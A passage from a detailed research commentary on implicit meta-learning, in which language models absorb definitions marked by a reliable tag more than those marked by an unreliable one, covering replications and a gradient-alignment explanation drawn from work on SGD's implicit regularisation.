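Their networks predict sequences of zeros and ones, like the tosses of a biased coin. At certain points, which the network isn't told about, someone in effect swaps the coin for another with a different bias. Each sequence counts as one task, with its own biases and its own switching points. The researchers draw a task $\tau$ with probability $\psi(\tau)$, generate a sequence from it and adjust the network to predict the sequence better. Over many repetitions, the network in effect trains on data from a mixture of all the tasks:

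$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\tau} \psi(\tau)\, \tau(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ symbols and $\tau(x_{1:n})$ is the probability that task $\tau$ produces it. For any predictor $\rho$, the expected loss in excess of the loss of the mixture itself is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[-\log \rho(x_{1:n}) + \log \xi(x_{1:n})\right] = D_{KL}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \ge 0.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right measures how far $\rho$ is from $\xi$ and is zero only if the two are the same. The best possible predictor is therefore the mixture. Its forecasts adapt to the sequence so far, because every new symbol makes some tasks more likely and others less so. A network that can represent this predictor, and whose training converges on it, will learn to adapt even though its objective does not explicitly include adaptation. This worked well in the experiments. One network, trained on sequences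 for which the researchers knew the optimal method, matched that method's performance on 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols.

After training, such a network adapts through its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading a sequence. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the same theory and identifies this kind of adaptation with in-context learning. In the work on aliases, the closest counterpart is the control with definitions in the prompt, not Stage 2.

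Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that they study learning across a series of parameter updates, whereas Genewein and colleagues study learning across the steps of one sequence. The two papers also differ in what "implicit" means. For Genewein and colleagues, adaptation follows from the objective, since a network that fails to adapt has a higher loss. In Stage 2, a model that absorbs all the definitions equally can have the same training loss as one that favours the reliable tag. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect the gap, and a proof like the one above, which finds the predictor with the lowest loss, can't explain it.

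### Trusting one source or discounting the other

One result for the new tag fits poorly with the paper's title. On entity attribution, the model named the right person more often for definitions with the new tag, which had no track record, than for definitions with the reliable tag, which had always marked true definitions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on all the data in a single stage, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

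This matters because the main result compares only the reliable and unreliable tags. The gap between them could arise because the model learned to absorb more from a source with a good record, less from a source with a bad one, or both. Distinguishing these explanations requires a neutral source for comparison, and the new tag is the obvious candidate. Taken at face value, the two-stage result favours the second explanation, since the unreliable tag falls below the neutral level and the reliable tag does not rise above it. However, single-stage training suggests that the model does learn to absorb more from the reliable source.

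But the new tag may not be neutral. By the end of Stage 1 the model has trained on the reliable tag 20,000 times, in 1,000 definitions with 20 repetitions each. The aliases and names it already associates with that tag might interfere with learning another definition that uses it, which wouldn't happen with a new tag. An unfamiliar string might also cause larger parameter changes at first, because the model predicts it badly. Both explanations are conjectures, but they fit the reversal, because in single-stage training the model sees all three tags from the beginning and none is newer than the others.

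Single-stage training doesn't provide a neutral tag either. Across the definitions from both stages, 1,320 have the reliable tag and only 320 have the new one, so the tags still differ in familiarity as well as in track record. The model also trains on the new definitions for about 1,300 updates instead of 40, alongside thousands of questions about other aliases. Any of these differences might explain the change in order.

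A fairer comparison would add a third tag that appears in Stage 1 as often as the other two, with definitions that are true half the time. Comparing the effect of definitions carrying each of the other tags with this baseline would show whether the model had learned to absorb more from reliable sources, less from unreliable ones, or both. Training the original Pythia model on the Stage 2 definitions alone would give a worse baseline, because that model would have had no practice with questions about aliases and might score lower for that reason.

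The uncertainty doesn't affect the gap between the two tags with a track record, which appears in both versions of the training, but it does limit what "trust more reliable sources" can mean. To use the paper's illustration, the results support the claim that a model will absorb more from Wikipedia than from 4chan once it has learned how reliable each one is, but they don't establish that it will absorb more from Wikipedia than from a website it has never encountered.

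## When the effect grows, shrinks or disappears

The main experiment uses one model, one dataset, one wording for the definitions, and tags that are either always right or always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran experiments that varied these choices.

### When the tags are sometimes wrong

Few real sources are as consistent as the tags in the main experiment. To loosen the link between tag and truth, the researchers added two groups of aliases to Stage 1, one with false definitions that carry the reliable tag and one with true definitions that carry the unreliable tag. They then varied the share of reliably tagged definitions that are true:

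$$\alpha = \frac{\text{aliases with a true definition and the reliable tag}}{\text{all aliases with a definition and the reliable tag}}.$$

They kept the share of unreliably tagged definitions that are false at the same value. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ is 1. With 1,000 definitions per tag, two lower values would give these numbers:

| | Reliable tag, true | Reliable tag, false | Unreliable tag, true | Unreliable tag, false |
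|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $\alpha = 0.95$ | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

At 0.5, half the definitions with each tag are true, so the tags give no information about truth. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors tested the models with the question "who is xyz?" and found that the tag made no difference here. The models still absorbed true definitions more than false ones, because the true ones agreed with the other training texts about the same alias.

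The gap between the tags grows as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the model absorbs false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. For example, the reliable tag might introduce "abc Socrates" while the answers about abc describe a 19th-century British king, and the unreliable tag might introduce "xyz Cleopatra" while the answers about xyz all fit Cleopatra. On average, a model trained on such data will identify abc as Socrates more readily than xyz as Cleopatra.

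A careful reader of the same texts would do the opposite. Nobody who lived in the UK in the 19th century can be Socrates, whatever the tag. For xyz, the tag makes the odds 19 to 1 against the definition, but the five answers are stronger evidence in its favour. Even if a false definition had an independent 50% chance of fitting each answer, it would fit all five only once in 32 cases. The combined odds would then be 32 to 19 in favour of Cleopatra, and the real odds should be better, since nationalities and occupations vary widely.

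The researchers conclude that at high $\alpha$ the model relies more on the definitions than on the training questions, but they don't explain why. A likely reason is that the tag is easier to use, since it appears in the definition itself. Linking an alias to the name that follows the reliable tag helps with 950 of the 1,000 aliases. Checking a definition against the answers would require the model to combine separate training texts for each alias. It can instead memorise the answers for the 50 exceptions and keep the link between abc and Socrates. No training text asks who abc is, so nothing directly corrects that link.

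This experiment separates the influence of the tag from the influence of agreement with the answers, which always coincide in the main version of Stage 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, agreement is enough to make the model favour some definitions, and at 0.95 the tag has the larger influence. A tag can therefore affect what the model absorbs without being perfectly reliable.

### Word order and the reversal curse

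The definitions in the main experiment put the tag first, then the alias, then the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six possible orders, with 20 runs of each. The table shows whether a gap between the reliable and unreliable tags appeared for the new aliases of Stage 2. In the examples, "qwerty" is the tag.

| Order | Example | Gap when naming the person | Gap on ordinary questions |
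|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, alias, name | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, tag, name | xyz qwerty Cleopatra | Yes | Yes |
| Alias, name, tag | xyz Cleopatra qwerty | No | Yes, but weaker |
| Name, alias, tag | Cleopatra xyz qwerty | No | Apparently, for unclear reasons |
| Tag, name, alias | qwerty Cleopatra xyz | No | No |
| Name, tag, alias | Cleopatra qwerty xyz | No | No |

The effect largely disappears when the name comes before the alias. This fits the reversal curse, which other researchers described at about the same time. A language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on "qwerty Cleopatra xyz" teaches the model to predict xyz after Cleopatra, but at test time the prompt contains xyz and the model has to produce Cleopatra or a fact about her. An update that makes xyz more likely after Cleopatra doesn't necessarily make Cleopatra more likely after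 xyz.

In these orders, the model also shows no significant gap between true and false definitions in Stage 1, so the problem begins before implicit meta-learning could have an effect. If the model can't use a definition to answer questions about the alias, the tag can't affect how much the model uses that definition.

When the tag comes last, after the alias and the name, a model like Pythia predicts "Cleopatra" after "xyz" before it has seen the tag, because it reads from left to right. That part of the loss has the same gradient whichever tag follows, so the tag can directly affect an update only through the loss on predicting the tag itself. This may explain why the gap on ordinary questions is smaller in this order, though Krasheninnikov and his coauthors don't discuss it.

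Even this weaker gap would occur by chance only about once in 20 million experiments if the tags made no difference (a p-value of $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$). Yet none of the four questions that ask for the person's name shows a significant gap in Stage 2. In the main experiment, the gap is larger on those questions, and nobody has explained the difference. In Stage 1, the same order produces a significant gap on all five tests, presumably because true definitions agree with the answers wherever the tag is placed.

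The order "Cleopatra xyz qwerty" gives the strangest result. On ordinary questions it produces no significant gap in Stage 1 ($p = 0.14$), but one seems to appear in Stage 2. During Stage 2, scores fall both for aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases that appear nowhere in the training data. The second drop must be a side effect of training on other texts. The gap therefore seems to come from the drop for aliases with the unreliable tag, which is weak evidence that the model absorbed the reliably tagged definitions. Krasheninnikov and his coauthors write that they are "not sure what is going on" and suspect a different mechanism.

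### Larger models and a second dataset

The effect is already visible in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and is stronger in larger ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this unsurprising because the experiment depends on facts the model has learned. A model that hasn't learned that Socrates never lived in the UK can't detect the conflict between "abc is Socrates" and answers that place abc there.

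This makes the trend hard to interpret, because larger models might be better at learning from tags or might know more about the 4,000 people. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could test which people each model knows and then compare the models only on people they all know.

The researchers also tested GPT-Neo, an older family of openly available language models, and the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. On the dataset of famous people, the larger GPT-Neo models and Llama 2 show both the advantage of true definitions in Stage 1 and the gap between tags in Stage 2. On the dataset of books, films and other creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo model shows both.

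The effect also appears on creative works in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, over 30 runs. The gap on ordinary questions is smaller than for famous people, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's difficulty. Knowledge may again play a part, since the model may have learned less about the average work than about the average person. The researchers chose people for their popularity on Wikipedia, but chose works by whether the knowledge base held enough facts for four questions.

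Training on both stages at once also produces the effect for creative works. For famous people, it gave about as large a gap as training on the stages one after the other. Each dataset had ten runs, and the gap between tags appeared on all four questions that ask for the name behind an alias. The researchers mistakenly left the naming test for false definitions out of these runs, so the runs can't show whether true definitions also have an advantage on that test. In joint training of the one-billion-parameter model, larger batches weakened the effect, which is relevant to its possible cause.

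### Uncertain results with T5

T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Google, differs from the other language models in having an encoder that reads an input and a separate decoder that writes an output. Training measures the loss only on the output, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues split the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" into the input "qwerty xyz" and the output "Cleopatra". They split the questions just before the answer.

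In the main text of the October 2023 preprint, the researchers report that the effect appears in three of the four combinations of dataset and training method. They are much more cautious in the captions to the plots:

| Training | Dataset | Main text | Captions: advantage of true definitions | Captions: gap between tags for new aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Famous people | Both effects | Seemingly present, barely visible | Clearly present |
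| Two stages | Creative works | Neither effect | Apparently absent | Apparently absent |
| Joint | Famous people | Both effects | Present, barely visible | Seemingly present, but unclear |
| Joint | Creative works | Both effects | Present, barely visible | Seemingly present, but unclear |

The results of joint training are unclear because accuracy falls during training. As with the order "Cleopatra xyz qwerty", a gap could appear because the model forgets one group faster than the other. The captions clearly support implicit meta-learning in only one combination, two-stage training on famous people.

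Even for famous people and two-stage training, the evidence from T5 comes from a single kind of test. T5 has near-zero accuracy on every question that asks who or what an alias stands for, although it was trained to produce exactly those names after the tag and the alias. The ordinary questions are easier to guess, and no second test confirms the T5 results on them. It is fair to say the effect replicates for famous people and two-stage training, but saying so for T5 as a whole would overstate the results.

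In the one clear result, T5's training loss doesn't cover the tag or the alias, so a model can apparently show the effect without being trained to predict either.

### A small model with no prior knowledge

Most of these experiments rely on facts the model learned in pre-training. To find out whether the effect depends on them, Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed a task with numbers and trained a small model on it from scratch.

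Each alias stands for a whole number from 0 to 99, so a definition might read "qwerty xyz 42". Each question is whether the alias's number appears in a list of eight numbers. For xyz, the answer is "Yes" to "2 31 95 42 8 27 6 74?" and "No" to "2 1 7 9 5 8 0 3?". Every alias in Stage 1 has 12 training questions, six with each answer. The test questions are also evenly split, so random guessing gets about half of them right.

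Of the 8,000 aliases, Stage 1 includes 3,200 that have true definitions with the reliable tag and 3,200 that have false definitions with the unreliable tag. Stage 2 has 800 new aliases for each tag. The model has the same design as Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, but starts with random parameters. It trains on the Stage 1 data 100 times and the Stage 2 data 40 times.

Both effects appear over 50 runs, so neither pre-trained knowledge nor a large model is necessary. This suggests that the trend across Pythia sizes has more to do with what the models know than with size itself.

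When the researchers gave the model more than 12 training questions per alias, it did much better on new questions, but the true definitions stopped making a difference. The training questions alone may have been enough to identify the right number. A list with the answer "Yes" contains the right number and seven others. If the lists are otherwise random, two such lists share an average of about 0.5 wrong numbers ($7 \times 7/99$), so six almost always leave a single candidate.

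The 12 questions thus already contain enough information to identify the number, and the definition helps a model that can't yet infer the number from the lists. With more questions, the model apparently learns enough from the answers and no longer needs the definition. This suggests that the effect will be weak when neither kind of definition helps the model predict anything, because training then does little to make it treat one tag as more useful than another.

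### Handwritten digits in place of text

Bruno Mlodozeniec's experiment on images is further from the original setting. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a network with 28.6 million parameters that does not predict text. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across an image.

An alias here is a three-by-three grid of digits, and the "entity" it stands for is a grid of labels, such as A and B, with one label for each digit. In a definition, the network receives the nine handwritten digits, with a row of small black and white squares above them as the tag, and has to output all nine labels. In a question, a border marks one digit, and the network has to output that digit's label and "no answer" for the other eight.

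For each alias with training questions, the researchers leave one of the nine positions out of those questions, so the network needs the definition to answer reliably about that position at test time. The researchers also draw the test digits from handwriting the network has not trained on, so it has to recognise the digits as well as remember the labels.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that true definitions improve the answers, and that the network does much better on new aliases defined with the reliable tag than on those defined with the unreliable one. This difference appears only with at least about 50 pairs of aliases and label grids, and it grows with more pairs. With few pairs, the network may be able to memorise each case separately and gain little from learning what the tags indicate, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

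The image experiment also addresses a weakness of the language model experiments, in which the model sees the same texts many times, unlike in most ordinary training. It draws new handwriting for every example, so the network almost certainly never sees the same image twice. But the same definitions recur in different handwriting across about 15 million training images (120,000 steps with 128 images each). The result shows that the effect doesn't require exact repetition, but it doesn't show that a network can learn this way from definitions it sees only once.

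The network trains on old and new aliases together, so this experiment doesn't separate learning the tags from learning the new definitions. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov calls the setting "somewhat contrived".

### How general the effect is

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the effect might be a general property of learning by stochastic gradient descent. Their evidence partly supports this. The effect appears in pre-trained language models, a small model trained from scratch and a convolutional network, so it can't depend entirely on language, prior knowledge or one network design.

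But each of these experiments uses data that the researchers built so that a tag would predict which definitions are useful. They show that quite different networks can develop the effect under suitable conditions, but they give little evidence of how often those conditions occur in ordinary training. The effect weakens or vanishes when the name comes before the alias, when the model probably knows too little about the subject, or when there are too few examples to learn from. Any of these situations could be common in real training data.

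All the networks in these experiments learn by gradient descent. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov lists how general the effect is as an open question and asks whether it would occur in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and normally learn without gradient descent. If it did, gradient descent could not be the whole explanation.

The models are also old for the field, all dating from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has seven billion parameters. No replication on a newer model appears to have been published, although one would be easy to miss. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since one run of the main experiment takes about six hours on a single Nvidia A100, a processor commonly used to train AI models.

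*Believe It or Not* (2025) has the closest later test. It varied the apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in training documents and found no strong effect on what a model absorbed. The experiment did not first train the model on which sources were reliable, so it is not a replication and doesn't contradict the original result. The trend across Pythia sizes gives some reason to expect the effect in newer and larger models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

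## Whether aligned gradients explain the effect

Nothing in Stage 2 rewards a model for treating the two tags differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore ask whether the training procedure itself could be responsible. Their gradient alignment hypothesis has three steps:

1. Training in small batches moves a model towards parameters at which different texts call for similar updates.
2. In Stage 1, the gradients of reliably tagged definitions therefore come to point in much the same direction as the gradients of the questions about the same aliases. This happens less for the unreliable tag.
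3. In Stage 2, an update on a new definition with the reliable tag then also shifts the model's answers about the new alias, although no question about that alias appears in training.

In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are "still not sure" how to explain the effect and list gradient alignment as one of three candidates.

### How a step on one text changes the loss on another

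Suppose a definition has the loss $L_D$ and the gradient $g_D$, and a question about the same alias has the loss $L_Q$ and the gradient $g_Q$. A training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_D$. For a small step, the loss on the question becomes approximately

$$L_Q(\theta - \eta g_D) \approx L_Q(\theta) - \eta\, g_D \cdot g_Q.$$

The inner product $g_D \cdot g_Q$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. If it is positive, learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely.

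A model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, illustrates this. Both parameters start at 0, and the definition's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(x-2)^2 + (y-1)^2]$, which is lowest at (2, 1). Its gradient at the start is (−2, −1), so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.2, 0.1). The table shows how that step changes the loss on three possible questions, whose losses have the same form but are lowest at different points.

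| Lowest point of the question's loss | Gradient at the start | Inner product with the definition's gradient | Cosine similarity | Squared distance | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.525 |
| (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | −4 | −0.8 | 18 | 2.5 | 2.925 |

Cosine similarity is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Squared distance is the squared length of the difference between the gradients. A step on the definition lowers the loss on the question when the gradients align and raises it when they oppose each other.

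The definition's own loss falls from 2.5 to 2.025 in all three cases. The hypothesis therefore fits the nearly equal training losses in Stage 2, because a model could learn "bgn Darwin" and "qwe Curie" equally well even if only the update on bgn improved its answers.

The example also shows that the third step of the hypothesis is very close to the effect it is meant to explain. If the gradients for "bgn Darwin" and for the answer "scientist" align, a small enough step on the definition must make "scientist" more likely. Measuring this alignment before Stage 2 therefore amounts to predicting the start of implicit meta-learning. Any mechanism that produced the effect, including one based on how the model retrieves stored definitions, would probably also produce some alignment. The hypothesis adds most where it names a cause, so the case for it depends heavily on the evidence from small batches.

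### The penalty on disagreement between gradients

The claim about small batches comes from *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares ordinary training, which takes steps of finite size, with gradient flow, an idealised process that follows the slope of the loss continuously.

Suppose the training program divides $N$ texts into $m$ batches of $B$ texts each. The first batch shifts the parameters, so the program computes the second batch's gradient at a slightly different point, and so on through the data. Smith and colleagues calculate the combined result of these shifts after one pass, averaged over every possible order of the batches. They find that the parameters end up close to where gradient flow would have taken them on a modified loss:

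$$\widetilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \nabla \hat{L}_k(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{L}_k$ is the loss on batch $k$. The second term acts as a penalty on large batch gradients, although no one wrote it into the training objective.

To see how the penalty depends on batch size, the researchers also average over the ways of dividing the texts into batches:

$$\mathbb{E}[\widetilde{L}(\theta)] = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma(\theta), \qquad \Gamma(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

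Here $L_i$ is the loss on a single text, and $\Gamma$ measures how far the gradients of individual texts lie from their average, so it is small when the texts would produce similar updates. When the batches are much smaller than the dataset, the weight on $\Gamma$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The alias data from both stages contain about 17,000 texts, so the weight is about eight times as large at a batch size of 32 as at 256. When one batch contains all the texts, $N-B$ is zero and this part of the penalty vanishes.

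Smith and colleagues tested the formula on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They added the penalty to the loss explicitly while training with a very small learning rate, and the classifier became more accurate on new images. The best strength for the explicit penalty, $2^{-6}$, was the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the formula suggests. They also tried taking 16 small steps on each batch, which weakens the implicit penalty, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%.

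These results make it plausible that the penalty affects what a network learns, but applying it to implicit meta-learning requires further assumptions. The derivation assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". It also describes the average over many orderings, not any single run. Most importantly, $\Gamma$ covers all the texts together, and the formula gives no special role to a definition and the questions about its alias. A model can reduce $\Gamma$ by making the gradients agree, but also by making them all smaller.

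Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reasoning suggests how the tags might affect learning. An update that links xyz to Cleopatra can also make "queen" more likely, so the gradients of a true definition and its questions can align. An update that links abc to Socrates makes "king" less likely, which conflicts with training on questions whose answer is "king". The model can reduce that conflict if updates on definitions with the unreliable tag barely change its answers. It would then treat tagged definitions of new aliases the same way. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

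### An alignment term in ordinary gradient steps

Nichol and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They consider two steps, on batches with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$. Let $\bar{g}_1$ and $\bar{g}_2$ be the gradients at the starting parameters, and let $\bar{H}_2$ be the Hessian of $L_2$, the table of second derivatives that gives the change in the gradient when the parameters move. By the second step the parameters have moved by $-\eta\bar{g}_1$, so the gradient that the program actually uses is

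$$g_2 \approx \bar{g}_2 - \eta\,\bar{H}_2\,\bar{g}_1.$$

Either batch could have come first. Averaged over the two orders, the product of Hessian and gradient becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{H}_2\,\bar{g}_1 + \bar{H}_1\,\bar{g}_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla(\bar{g}_1 \cdot \bar{g}_2).$$

This is the direction in which the inner product of the two gradients grows fastest. The term has a minus sign in the formula for $g_2$, and the program subtracts $g_2$ from the parameters, so the signs cancel and the step increases alignment. Over $k$ consecutive steps, the ratio of the alignment term to the ordinary gradient is proportional to $k-1$. The same term appears in MAML, with a larger weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary training might do some of what MAML does by design.

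In Nichol and colleagues' analysis, however, all the batches in a sequence come from one task. Stage 1 mixes texts about thousands of people, and only about one in 13,000 possible pairs of texts combines a definition with a question about the same alias (a calculated figure). Any pressure towards alignment acts on every pair, but only these pairs could help with new definitions. They might still matter if the gradients of unrelated texts hardly interact, but nobody seems to have measured whether those gradients do.

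Nichol and colleagues also describe a problem in which ordinary training on mixed tasks fails. The tasks are sine waves with random heights and shifts. The waves average to zero, so a network trained on the mixture learns to predict zero everywhere. Their method, Reptile, finds starting parameters from which the network can closely fit a new wave after 32 gradient steps on ten of its points. Definitions are easier in one respect, because an alias identifies the questions that go with its definition, while a single point doesn't identify its wave. A network trained on mixed data can therefore learn something useful from aliases, but the sine wave example shows that an alignment term doesn't guarantee meta-learning.

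The alignment term also doesn't depend on small batches. If the program took two steps on the entire dataset, $\bar{g}_1$ and $\bar{g}_2$ would be the same gradient and the term would still appear. Smith and colleagues' calculation contains the same products of Hessians and gradients, but it removes the part that gradient flow would also produce. The prediction about batch size therefore comes only from their analysis.

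### Measuring alignment before Stage 2

To test the second step of the hypothesis, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the gradients of definitions with the gradients of questions about the same aliases. For a group of $n$ aliases with $k$ questions each, they computed the average

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\rho(d_i, q_{ij}),$$

where $d_i$ is the gradient of the definition of alias $i$, $q_{ij}$ is the gradient of the $j$-th question about that alias together with its answer, and $\rho$ is the inner product, the cosine similarity or the squared distance. Each gradient averages over the tokens of one text and covers all the model's parameters. The researchers would have preferred to compare every pair of texts, but a gradient for a billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes (at four bytes per parameter), and they could hold only a few in memory at once.

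The researchers took the most important measurements for the new Stage 2 aliases before the model trained on any text about them. They averaged the results over ten runs for these aliases and five for the Stage 1 aliases.

| Measure | Stage 1 aliases | New aliases, before Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | More alignment with the reliable tag | More alignment with the reliable tag |
| Cosine similarity | More alignment with the reliable tag | More alignment with the reliable tag |
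| Squared distance | More alignment with the reliable tag | No difference, or less alignment with the reliable tag |

The comparison for new aliases is especially informative because only the tags differ systematically between their definitions. Stage 1 must therefore have changed how a definition's gradient relates to questions about an alias the model has never seen.

The result for squared distance is awkward because squared distance is the closest of the three measures to what Smith and colleagues' penalty reduces. For $n$ texts with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the penalised quantity is

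$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert g_j - g_k \rVert^2,$$

which is half the average squared distance over all pairs. If the penalty had produced the alignment, one might expect smaller distances for the reliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues reply that definitions with the reliable tag have larger gradients. Squared distance depends on length as well as direction:

$$\lVert g_D - g_Q \rVert^2 = \lVert g_D \rVert^2 + \lVert g_Q \rVert^2 - 2\,g_D \cdot g_Q.$$

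A larger inner product always means a smaller distance if the gradients' lengths stay fixed, but the distance can increase as they grow, even if their directions agree just as well. In the first row of the numerical example, tripling both gradients would leave their cosine similarity at 0.8 but raise their squared distance from 2 to 18, the same as for the opposed gradients in the last row.

This reply accounts for the numbers, and cosine similarity shows that the alignment is not just a by-product of longer gradients. But it doesn't fully support the link to the penalty, because a penalty on large gradients as well as disagreement gives no obvious reason for the reliable tag to produce larger ones. In the theory's favour, the penalty acts directly only on texts in the training data, and all three measures agree for the Stage 1 aliases. The smaller distances there are consistent with the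 penalty, but they could also arise because a true definition and its questions describe the same person.

The researchers report that the gradients of the questions also appear larger in the group with the reliable tag. Before Stage 2, the model cannot tell the two groups of questions apart, so this difference should be due to chance. If chance can produce a visible difference between questions, small differences in the other measurements could be due to chance too.

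Larger gradients might contribute to the effect even without alignment. Each Stage 2 batch mixes definitions with different tags and averages their gradients, so definitions with larger gradients have more influence on the update. The nearly equal training losses limit how much this can contribute.

### Changing the batch size

If small batches cause the alignment, larger batches should weaken implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to convergence on the Stage 1 and Stage 2 data together. The gap between the tags shrank as the batch size increased and, according to the October 2023 preprint, effectively disappeared when each batch contained the full dataset.

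This is the best evidence for the first step of the hypothesis, but it has an obvious rival explanation. The model's overall performance also declines as the batches grow, and a model that has learned little from any definition can't show much of a gap between two kinds of definition. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through 17,000 texts takes about 530 updates at a batch size of 32, about 66 at 256 and one with the full dataset. Training until convergence reduces this problem, but two models whose training losses have levelled off may still differ in how much they have internalized.

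The trend may not hold for the smallest batches either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that in the ICML version of the experiment it "might be showing signs of reversal" at a batch size of 32, where the penalty should be stronger than at any larger size. The experiment has only five runs for each batch size, so the apparent reversal could be noise. Very small batches may also cause other problems that hide the benefit.

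Smith and colleagues' experiments suggest cleaner tests. The penalty depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so doubling both should leave the effect about as strong as before, at least while the batches remain much smaller than the dataset. Raising the learning rate alone should strengthen the effect. One could also train with very large batches and add the penalty to the loss explicitly. If the gap between the tags then returned, that would be much stronger evidence than its disappearance, because poor learning couldn't explain the return. The explicit penalty had a computational overhead of five to ten times in Smith and colleagues' image experiments, and no one appears to have tried it on aliases.

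### The optimizer does not match the theory

Smith and colleagues analyse plain SGD and leave other methods to later work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned their language models mainly with Adafactor and trained the image network with a version of Adam. Both are adaptive methods, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so parameters with consistently small gradients still move by a useful amount.

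This rescaling changes which gradients count as aligned. In the numerical example, the gradient of the question whose loss is lowest at (−1, 2) had an inner product of exactly zero with the definition's gradient, and the question's loss hardly changed. If an adaptive method instead moved both parameters by 0.1, that loss would fall from 2.5 to 2.41, although the inner product of the original gradients would still be zero. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment without this rescaling, so their measurements describe the effect of a plain SGD step more accurately than that of the steps their models took.

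The implicit penalty also changes. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives the corresponding correction for Adam and a related method, RMSProp. It involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's squared length. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the correction either penalises this sum or hinders its reduction. The paper describes the second case as typical, which is roughly the opposite of what the gradient alignment hypothesis requires.

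Batch size can still matter for such methods. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) examines how random batches affect Adam's bias toward "sharp" regions, where small changes to the parameters alter the loss a lot. One of Adam's settings controls how long the squares of earlier gradients influence its updates. With small batches, prolonging this influence can counteract the bias toward sharp regions, but with large batches it strengthens the bias. Results from small and large batches might therefore differ, but the analysis concerns sharpness and does not directly address whether a definition's gradient agrees with the gradients of its questions.

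The mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis, since Adafactor might favour agreement for reasons these analyses don't cover. But it does mean the result can't be derived from Smith and colleagues' formula. Repeating the main experiment with plain SGD would at least test the theory under the conditions it describes.

### A training bias that does not need small batches

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, connect out-of-context reasoning to another bias of gradient descent. They train a model on facts such as "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris", then test whether it infers that Raul speaks French. It tends to do so, but if the training texts state that Alice codes in Java, it also tends to infer that Raul codes in Java.

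The researchers tested five language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For 20% of the invented people, the training data contained both facts, and for the rest only one. The researchers ranked the missing fact among ten candidates by the probability the model gave each, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairings of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. For false or arbitrary pairings, it was between 0.15 and 4.55, and random ordering would give 4.5. The models often learned arbitrary associations, but not reliably.

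To explain this, Huang and colleagues study a much simpler network with one attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. They compare a version that multiplies two separately trained matrices to produce its scores with one that trains their product as a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same functions and fit the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices infers the missing facts.

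The reason is that gradient descent leads them to different solutions. With a single matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With two matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when the rows follow a common pattern. A simplified case shows the difference. The rows of this table stand for people and the columns for facts, and training fixes every entry except $x$:

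$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The Frobenius norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where it is about 1.73, compared with 2 at $x = 1$. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore fills in the missing fact about Raul by copying the pattern from Alice, whether or not the pattern makes sense.

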